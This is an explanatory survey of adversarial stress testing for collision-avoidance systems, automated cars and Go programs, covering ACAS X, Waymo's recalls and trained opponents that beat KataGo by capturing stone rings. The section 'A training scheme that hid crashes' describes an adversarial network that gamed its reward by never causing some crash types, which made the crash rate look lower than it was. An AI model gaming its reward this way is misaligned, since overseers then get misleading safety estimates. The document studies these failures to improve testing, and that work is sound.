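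When a new system replaces an old one, its developers particularly want to know whether it fails where the old one was safe. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) adapts the search to find such failures. It runs two simulators, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, from the same start with the same seeds. The disturbances are identical until the two systems give different advice and the flights diverge.

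For each simulator $i$, let $g_i$ be $R_E$ if its encounter ends in a near collision and $-d_i$ if it does not. The reward at the end is

$$g_1-g_2,$$

and each earlier step earns $\log p_1+\log p_2$. The search therefore tries to bring the ACAS X aircraft together while keeping the TCAS aircraft apart, using events that are likely in both simulators.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting encounters and kept the ten best sequences from each. Each search ran 3,000 simulations and took three hours on one processor. Of the 27,000 sequences, 28 contained a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and these came from only 10 starting encounters. They also searched for the reverse, a near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X, and found 39 sequences from 22 starting encounters.

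They find it reassuring that the search found 39 percent more failures for TCAS, since random simulations also favour ACAS X. The number of starts that led to a failure is a better basis for comparison, because the ten sequences kept from one search may be nearly the same. There were 22 such starts for TCAS and 10 for ACAS X. These numbers are small, and if the two systems were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 5 percent of the time. The much larger random simulations are stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer overall.

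The individual encounters are more informative than the totals. In one, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. With TCAS, which gave no advice, they passed safely. With ACAS X, which advised both to level off, they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. ACAS X then strengthened its advice in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together because they had already crossed. In another, one aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS prevented the near collision by warning both pilots earlier than ACAS X did.

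ACAS X gives fewer needless alerts partly because it waits longer, but these encounters show that waiting is risky when aircraft climb or descend very fast. TCAS had different problems. In one failure, delayed responses to its advice and then to its reversal made the aircraft cross in altitude three times. ACAS X resolved the same encounter by advising the pilots slightly earlier and not reversing its advice.

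### What "most likely" leaves out

The reward gives the search the same bonus for every near collision, whether the two aircraft hit each other or pass 490 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically. After finding one, the search selects only for more probable routes to a near collision, so it may miss a direct hit that is slightly less likely. A tester who cares more about severe failures than likely ones would need a different reward.

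The search may also return the same failure many times. Lipkis and Agogino point out that, with enough training, all of its best results will be minor variations of the most likely route to failure. Restarting from different positions helps only if a different failure is the most likely one there. When Lee and colleagues ran the differential search, they added a heavy penalty for pilots who accelerated hard against the advice, because the ACAS X team already knew about that failure and wanted to see others. This works for known failures, but someone has to recognise each one and write a penalty for it.

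Lee and colleagues report a likelihood of $5.3\times10^{-18}$ for the altitude-crossing encounter. This value is a probability density, so its size depends on the units, and a small value does not mean that the encounter will never happen. If the simulator measured turn rates in radians instead of degrees, the density of each turn would be about 57 times as large. Over 40 seconds, that would multiply the value for a single aircraft by about $10^{70}$ without changing how often the encounter occurs.

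Lee and colleagues use the densities only to compare encounters. Lipkis and Agogino object even to this, because the density of one exact route leaves out the similar routes around it. For example, suppose two kinds of failure each depend on a single disturbance. One has a density of 10 over a range 0.001 wide, giving a probability of 0.01. The other has a density of 1 over a range 0.1 wide, giving a probability of 0.1. The search returns the first, although the second happens ten times as often. Their objection is right if the aim is to rank kinds of failure, as developers usually need to do.

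Finally, the result depends on the encounter model. In these tests, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always followed the system's advice after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by bad measurements or by pilots ignoring the advice. The model also overstated some dangers because it left out the effect of the early traffic alert, which makes real pilots less likely to swerve suddenly towards another aircraft. In one differential failure, it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

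### Small drones and the probability of a failure

ACAS sXu is the version for small drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. In January 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues presented a stress test of a prototype in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*. They counted a near collision only within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, because drones are small. They also replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, and it performed significantly better than the tree search.

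A trained network can also apply what it has learned to new starting positions, whereas the tree search has to begin again for each one. In a case study of ACAS sXu, Lipkis and Agogino report that their network had a 97 percent success rate in causing failures. That figure measures how effective the network is as an opponent, not how often drones would nearly collide in ordinary flight.

To estimate that, Lipkis and Agogino add a second stage. They run the simulator with disturbances centred on the network's choices, mix in some ordinary ones, and use importance sampling to correct for the extra failures. Centring the disturbances on one known failure instead estimates the probability of that kind of failure alone. They have not published these probabilities for ACAS sXu, but they tested the method on a toy problem with a known answer, in which a small aircraft drifts sideways in gusts as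 it approaches a runway and fails if it lands too far to either side.

The true failure probability was about 4.0 in 10 trillion, so random testing would need about 2.5 trillion episodes on average to see one failure. After 25,000 training episodes and 10 million test episodes, the method estimated 3.3 in 10 trillion, with a standard error of 1.4. That is close, but if the network has not finished learning, the estimate is consistently too low, so a poor search makes the aircraft look safer than it is.

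*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) replaces importance sampling with a less erratic method. The method starts from a failure the search has found and randomly changes the whole sequence of disturbances. If the new sequence no longer ends in failure, the method rejects it. If the new sequence still fails and is at least as likely as the old one, the method accepts it, and if it is half as likely, the method accepts it half the time. After many repetitions, the sequences occur in the same proportions as among naturally occurring failures, so the developer gets a representative sample instead of repeated copies of the most likely route.

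To estimate the failure probability, the method also samples from a series of distributions that lead gradually from ordinary flights to failed ones. In another toy problem, a drone moves randomly up or down by about a metre at each of five steps, and it fails if it drops more than 15 metres. The true probability of failure is 9.9 in a trillion. About 10 million simulated flights gave an estimate of 8.6 in a trillion, with a standard error of roughly a factor of 1.8 either way. Over 1,000 repetitions, the method tended to overestimate slightly, which is safer than underestimating.

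Their other example contains a deliberate programming error. A controller keeps a drone hovering near the centre of a square, but a sign error stops it from correcting the drone's position along narrow diagonal strips. The error rarely matters, because gusts usually push the drone out of a strip before it reaches the edge of the square. Ten million random flights produced no failures, but the search found the strips in about 10,000 flights without access to the controller's code.

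Even when the calculation is exact, a small error in the model can make the estimated failure probability very wrong. In the altitude problem, making the random changes 10 percent larger raises the true failure probability more than fiftyfold, from 9.9 to about 540 in a trillion, but the most likely route to failure is still a steady run of downward pushes. A developer can therefore use a rough model of the gusts to learn how the drone is most likely to fail, but needs a very accurate model to estimate how often it will fail.

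## Automated cars in simulated traffic and on public roads

To estimate how often an automated car will crash, a developer likewise needs an accurate model of how other drivers behave. The alternative is to count crashes on real roads, which takes too long to do before release. Researchers at the University of Michigan have found a way to measure very low crash rates in simulated traffic. The recalls that the robotaxi company Waymo filed in 2025 and 2026 were for failures that this method was not designed to find.

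### The mileage argument

About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to prove with 95 percent confidence that it is at least this safe. This estimate again follows from the rule of three, with a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death during those miles would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

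Estimating the death rate precisely takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence, a developer would need to observe $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, which would take nearly 9 billion miles at the human rate. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimate that the miles required range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions, depending on what a developer wants to prove. They conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

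Actual test programmes cover far fewer miles. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) gives the total for all companies with testing permits in the year to November 2025. At that pace, these companies would together need about 30 years to reach RAND's figure. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the state's new rules require a manufacturer of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing. A car that completes 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate of 6 per 100,000 miles, roughly 30 times that of an average human driver.

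As with any retrained agent, the count of miles driven also starts again when the software changes. A company that releases a new version every few months therefore cannot drive each version hundreds of millions of miles before releasing it.

### Traffic that turns hostile for a moment

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues built simulated traffic that is much more dangerous than real traffic but can still be used to estimate the crash rate of real traffic as they modelled it. They began with a model of normal driving, fitted to large sets of recordings from everyday trips. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each background car a probability for each of 33 moves: a left or right lane change, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration.

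The hostile version changes very little of this:

1. A formula estimates how likely the tested car is to crash within about the next second.
2. While that danger is negligible, every background car drives normally.
3. When there is danger, the formula picks out the background car that poses the most and the manoeuvre that would be most threatening.
4. A neural network sets the probability $\varepsilon$ that this car makes that manoeuvre. The car's other moves share the remaining $1-\varepsilon$ in their normal proportions, and all the other cars go on driving normally.

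Each crash then receives an importance-sampling weight, which is the product of the ratios of normal to altered probability at every step. Suppose a driver would normally cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the network raises this to once in 10. If the car cuts in, the weight is divided by 1,000. If it does not, the weight is multiplied by $0.9999/0.9 \approx 1.11$. A crash that follows one such cut-in therefore counts as roughly a thousandth of a crash.

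The weights stay manageable because the network alters only one car, and only at dangerous moments. If it altered every car at every step, each weight would be a product of thousands of ratios, and a few episodes with very large weights would dominate the estimate.

### Dropping 99.3 percent of the training steps

The network learns by reinforcement learning when a hostile manoeuvre is useful. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the training algorithm adjusts the network by

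$$\hat Q(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the estimated value of the action, $\pi$ is the network's policy, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters.

On an open road, nothing that the background cars do in the next tenth of a second affects the chance of a crash. $Q$ then has the same value for every action, and the average adjustment is

$$Q\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = Q\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

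A single adjustment is usually not zero, however, so these steps add noise but no information. Feng and colleagues leave them out of training and connect the remaining steps, which keeps the average adjustment the same but makes individual adjustments vary much less.

They tested this on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight cars nearest the tested car and earned 20 points for each crash it caused. Their method discarded 80.5 percent of the episodes completely and 99.3 percent of all steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining steps, while a network trained on all the steps made no progress.

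In one crash, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes into it. Removing the 28 harmless steps in between lets credit for the crash pass directly from the second manoeuvre to the first.

Feng and colleagues prove that discarding harmless steps never makes the adjustments noisier. They also show that the noise falls by about 99.3 percent if dangerous and harmless steps are equally noisy, an assumption they argue is realistic only early in training. The danger formula has to flag every state that matters, because the network learns nothing from states the formula misses.

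### A training scheme that hid crashes

For the main task, the network's aim is to make the crash-rate estimate as precise as possible. Feng and colleagues derive its reward from the variance of that estimate:

$$r = -\,I\,W_\pi\,W_b.$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the tested car crashes and 0 otherwise, $W_\pi$ is the weight of the episode under the network being trained, and $W_b$ is its weight under whichever policy generated the training data. A large weight means that the network causes that crash too rarely, so the penalty is large.

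When the network generates its own training data, which is the natural way to train it, it can also avoid the penalty by never causing a certain kind of crash, because every episode without a crash earns zero, the highest reward available. Suppose two kinds of crash each occur once in a million normal episodes. The network learns to cause the first kind once in 100 episodes, with a weight of 0.0001 each time, and almost never causes the second. A test of ordinary length will then give a crash rate of one in a million, half the true rate, and the training data will contain no crashes of the second kind to correct the network.

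Feng and colleagues observed this problem. Their network caused more and more crashes as it trained, which looked like progress, but its estimate of the crash rate was too low. They solved this by generating the training data with a fixed policy that makes the hostile manoeuvre with a probability of 0.01. This policy keeps producing crashes of the kinds the network fails to cause, and the network is penalised heavily for each one until it starts to cause them itself.

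### From 190 million tests to 91,000

Feng and colleagues ran each test until the 90 percent confidence interval reached no more than 30 percent above or below the estimate. In normal traffic, this precision requires about $(1.645/0.3)^2 \approx 30$ crashes. On a simulated two-lane highway, one of their driving models crashed about once in 6.3 million 400-metre tests, so 30 crashes would take about 190 million tests. In the hostile traffic, it crashed about once in 310 tests before weighting, or about 20,000 times as often.

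The average number of tests fell by a factor of only about 2,100, to 91,000. Those tests contain roughly 290 crashes, and that many are needed because crashes with unequal weights provide less information than the same number of ordinary ones.

| Setting | Tests in normal traffic | Tests in hostile traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
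| Highway, 3 lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| Highway, 3 lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Longer trips need fewer tests because each offers more chances to crash. Even so, the hostile traffic cut the simulated driving needed for a 25-kilometre trip, about the length of an average American commute, from more than 40 million kilometres to 45,000. The same traffic also worked on a second driving model without retraining, and testing was about 1,000 times as fast as in normal traffic.

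To check the estimates, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests of the first model in normal traffic. Their results matched the weighted estimates from hostile traffic, both overall and for separate types of crash. The match for separate types is weaker evidence because, at the measured rate, the normal-traffic tests would have included only about 37 crashes across all types.

In the track tests, a real Lincoln sedan drove on an empty track among virtual cars. In Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the project's leader, Henry Liu, describes this as a mixed reality. The huge reductions in the last two rows are not comparable with the others because Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic model for those rows. With the full model, they expected to need around 10,000 laps, too many for a university team.

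The Lincoln also received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the tests did not measure how well its cameras and laser sensors would have detected them. In these track tests, reinforcement learning trained the traffic, while the Lincoln planned its route and movements with conventional software.

### Unbiased relative to what?

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning they have the same expected value as tests in their model of normal traffic. They also say the model represents real-world safety because it comes entirely from recorded driving, but their experiments do not test this much stronger claim. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the model predicts, crashes that require one such cut-in will be twice as common as estimated, and crashes that require two will be about four times as common.

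The model also leaves out categories of danger. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides a driving situation into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. Their tests mainly vary the road geometry and the moving objects. They suggest adding other layers, such as weather, once enough data is available.

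Even within the model, an estimate can be too low if the danger formula is wrong about the tested car. Yang, Bai and colleagues, including Feng, acknowledge this weakness in their group's earlier method in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024). That method used a stand-in model to predict where the tested car would be unsafe, and it rarely tested situations that were dangerous for the tested car but not for the stand-in. The 2023 method chooses its hostile car and manoeuvre with a similar formula, so it may share the weakness. Yang and colleagues use several stand-ins and adjust the mixture as test results come in.

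### Keeping hostile traffic believable

Importance sampling keeps absurd traffic from distorting a crash-rate estimate, because a crash gets a tiny weight if it results from a background car doing something that real drivers almost never do. A search that simply counts crashes would count that crash like any other. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, warn that hostile traffic trained only to cause collisions produces bizarre ones, such as two cars meeting rear to rear, which lead to ineffective tests and misleading safety reports. They train a network to imitate recorded drivers, then reward their hostile cars for resembling it as well as for causing danger.

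*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes an attacker that stays close to a model of normal traffic. Its ideal attacker picks a background car's path $y$ with probability

$$P_{\text{adv}}(y) \propto P_{\text{normal}}(y)\,e^{-J(y)/\tau},$$

where $J(y)$ is the return that the tested car earns when it meets that path, and $\tau$ sets how far the attacker may depart from normal driving. Suppose a gentle slowdown leaves the tested car with a return of 10, and a sudden swerve, which is 100 times rarer, reduces it to 0. With $\tau = 1$, the attacker picks the swerve about 220 times as often as the slowdown. With $\tau = 5$, it picks the swerve only 7 percent as often.

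This attacker aims to lower the tested car's return, not only to cause collisions, so it can also find failures such as leaving the road. But if the reward has no penalty for a failure, such as passing a stopped school bus, nothing in the reward directs the attacker toward that failure.

### School buses that Waymo's cars drove past

Waymo carries passengers in cars without drivers in 15 US cities. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It owns every car and usually fixes the defect with a software update. The recalls show how a driving policy can pass its developer's tests and still fail on the road. They are not evidence of a weakness in reinforcement learning, because Waymo does not state in the filings whether it used that method to train the software.

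US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off.

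The first known case came on 22 September, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely. Its engineers noticed in October that cases were rising, and Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, but GovTech quotes a letter from the Austin school district about a Waymo car that passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. In Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA official asks Waymo about 19 incidents the district had documented.

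A stopped school bus is among the easiest road situations to foresee. Waymo does not say which school-bus tests the August release had passed. The fault came from an interaction between two features that each made sense, and it arose after a change to a third part of the software, so testing each feature separately could have missed it. A test in which a bus keeps its stop arm out for a long time, while the car waits where it might seem to block the bus, would have been more likely to catch the fault. Waymo would also have needed to repeat that test on every new release.

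Waymo's cars went on passing stopped school buses after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after 17 November 2025, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The fix may still have had some effect, because the faulty release was on the road for only about two months before it, while NHTSA had many more months afterwards in which to find incidents.

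### Closed lanes and flooded roads

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at recognising closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes such cases to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

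Waymo suspended freeway driving again and updated the software. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. But cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the NHTSA notice that Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, and three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars to 5 November. If these are the same cars, the accounts conflict on whether they entered the lanes before or after the update.

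California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the latest construction-zone incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It then stopped using freeways in every market (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November, it filed two more recalls. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles; one concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns vehicles not staying stopped when police direct traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

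Road works are as foreseeable as school buses, and the highway authorities had planned the Phoenix closures in advance. Waymo expands its service in stages that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, but its filings do not show how many kinds of closure it had tried. By November, it knew about the problem, had designed a remedy and had judged the cars ready to return to freeways. Either it tested the remedy on too few of the ways crews close a lane, or the simulated closures were easier to recognise than real ones.

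Waymo dealt differently with flooding. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an interim remedy, applied to 3,791 vehicles the same day, that kept the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrows the operating distribution without changing the policy. It is quick and probably effective if the weather forecasts and maps are good enough.

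The flooded car had detected the water, and the cars at the school buses had stopped or slowed for them, but all of them then did the wrong thing. A test that only checks whether a car detects a hazard would have passed them all. A test that only counts collisions would have passed at least the cars at the school buses. Testing in more hostile traffic, as Feng and colleagues do, would not have done much to reveal these errors either, because their tests leave out the layers that include stop arms, cones and floodwater.

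Developers can turn each failure on the road into a permanent test. Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, proposes rebuilding real events in a simulator, varying them, and rerunning the riskiest on later versions. Liu ranks events by time to collision, distance to other objects, lane departure, jerkiness and actual collisions. A car that drives slowly and smoothly past a stopped school bus with no child nearby could score low on all five, so a developer would need to add traffic violations to the ranking.

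### Crash rates and the events they leave out

Waymo's cars may still be much safer than human drivers on average. In the December 2025 statement that announced its school-bus recall, the company said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, or about 92 percent fewer, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Crash rates count collisions such as the one NHTSA is investigating from 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. A low crash rate is compatible with the school-bus problem because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the rate.

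Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that RAND calculated ten years earlier. At the national average rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that the cars are as good as people at avoiding fatal crashes. The comparison would also be rough, because Waymo drives mostly in cities and has changed its software many times. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparisons of injury rates are much more reliable.

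Waymo does not rely on crash rates alone. An early study, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), presents crash rates as one of several contributions to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The company also describes its crash data as a retrospective check, separate from its decision that the cars are ready.

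Every Waymo car with the same software has the same fault, whereas one human driver's mistake does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it. Seven cars entered construction lanes in a single day. RAND's calculation treats each mile as an independent trial, so it overstates the evidence for a fleet's safety if millions of its miles came before the first lane closure of a kind that the software cannot handle. People also pass stopped school buses and drive into construction zones, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. If the cars make these mistakes less often than people, a defender could argue that the recalls hold them to an unfair standard, which is a fair point about the total number of children at risk but does not account for the shared fault.

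## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

In a competitive game, the other player wants the agent to lose and can repeat whatever works. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The trained opponent won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat that opponent.

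### A rating is an average over opponents

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search, the method Lee and colleagues used to look for near collisions between aircraft. Users limit the search by setting a number of visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

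Go players compare their strength by Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted share of games that A wins is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Ratings are usually fitted so that each player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number. A rating therefore reflects a player's total score against everyone, and a few strange defeats barely change it. Suppose a program wins 98 percent of 10,000 games against opponents who all have the same rating, which puts it 676 points above them. If ten of those games had been against people with a method that always beats it, its rating would be less than 10 points lower.

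Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with 512 visits had a rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human. At those ratings, KataGo should win about 98 percent of games against that player. The estimate comes from a chain of matches between programs, anchored to a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. It relies on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones.

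### Practising against a frozen copy

When KataGo trains against itself, both sides improve together. Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained only the opponent, a much smaller network that started with random weights. When the opponent searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker therefore needs a copy of KataGo to run, but doesn't need to see its weights. An untrained opponent would lose every game against the full program, so the researchers started with an early version of KataGo that did not search. They moved on to stronger versions and larger search budgets as the opponent's win rate rose.

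The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed when it was behind on points under the rules it was using. The opponent won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still matter, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the rule created a new fault, because in some positions any move loses stones and passing is correct. Another opponent learned to set up such positions and beat the repaired program, although that opponent lost to the original KataGo.

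Training against the repaired program also produced a much more effective opponent, using 14 percent as much computing as it took to train KataGo. The opponent beat KataGo with or without the passing rule. The table shows its results without the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 percent |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97 percent |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 percent |
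| 10 million | 50 | 72 percent |

More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### A ring of stones

The opponent first builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The opponent then slowly encircles the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. In one game that a Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

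David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information around the ring but has no way to detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found that breaking a ring by changing the colour of one stone could greatly change KataGo's evaluation, even when the change barely affected the game.

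Apart from this strategy, the opponent plays badly. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked at about the level of a novice. But a player who won 97 percent of games against KataGo through ordinary strength would need a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, so no single rating can describe the opponent's results against both KataGo and people.

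Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying the opponent's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest available on KGS at the time. Pelrine won again after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal this weakness, because such rings are very rare in normal games, but Wu had already come across it. Writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he dates its discovery to about 2020 or 2021 and says that the other Go programs he tested shared it. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody knew that a player could exploit it consistently.

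### Repairs that stopped only the known attacks

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the repair seemed to have worked, as the original opponent won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against repaired versions, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

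Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. In the first, they alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest opponent and training the opponent to beat the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In the second, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which works outwards from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. With enough search, the new program played at about the level of the best humans.

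| Program | Wins by known opponents | Wins by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0 | 47 percent at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0 | 65 percent at 4,096 visits, 27 percent at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 0 to 3 percent | 75 percent at 4,096 visits, 56 percent at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | About 3 percent | 59 percent at 4,096 visits, 42 percent at 65,536 |
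| Vision transformer | 2.5 percent | 78 percent at 65,536 visits |

All the new opponents in the table used rings. They varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person would see these attacks as variations on one idea, and the same defence works against them all, which is to capture the inner group before the ring is captured. Programs that had trained on some variations still lost to others, so they had evidently not learned the general rule.

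Another new opponent exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back, but couldn't because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. This opponent won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, easily enough search for superhuman play. Wu added examples from it and from the ring opponent that had won 65 percent to KataGo's training data. Against the May 2024 version, their win rates fell to 0 and 3 percent, but the next ring opponent won 75 percent.

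The repairs did make attacks harder. Several opponents did well only when the program did little searching. The attack on the vision transformer took more than four times as much computing as training the transformer itself, counting the original opponent's training.

Ratings are a poor guide to whether a repair has helped. After nine rounds, KataGo's rating was about 107 points lower than the original version's, and the original won 66 percent of games between the two. A user who chose by rating would pick the original, which loses 97 percent of its games to the first ring opponent. The vision transformer became stronger as it trained, but also more vulnerable to that opponent.

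*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result from mixing convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of Wang and colleagues' recorded games, the mixed network reduced the attack's success from 70 to 24 percent, and it played better Go than a purely convolutional one. But resisting recorded attacks is weak evidence that a network will resist new ones. The vision transformer, for example, lost only 2.5 percent of games to the original opponent but 78 percent to one trained against it.

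### How hard the tester tried

Since a determined attacker may eventually beat any program, Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much computing the attack takes. In simplified form, the robustness of a policy $\pi$ at level $p$ is

$$C_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi'}\{\text{computing needed to train } \pi' : P(\pi' \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p\},$$

where the opponent $\pi'$ may use no more computing per move than $\pi$. A copy of the program wins half its games against the original, so at $p = 0.5$ the cost can never exceed the cost of training the program itself. An attack is interesting if it costs much less. Testers can find only an upper limit on $C_p$, the cost of the cheapest successful attack so far.

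A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. One opponent trained against the nine-round version won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, and more training stopped helping. The opponent from the ninth round won 59 percent at 4,096 visits, so a tester who had only the other opponent could have wrongly concluded that a larger search budget made the program safe. An opponent's progress during training is also hard to predict. The first ring opponent improved little for several hundred days of processor time before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

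An auditor should therefore train new opponents against the repaired agent, from more than one starting point, and report how much computing the training used. Replaying the old failures shows only whether the repair still works on them. To test whether it generalises, the auditor needs failures that the developer has not trained on.

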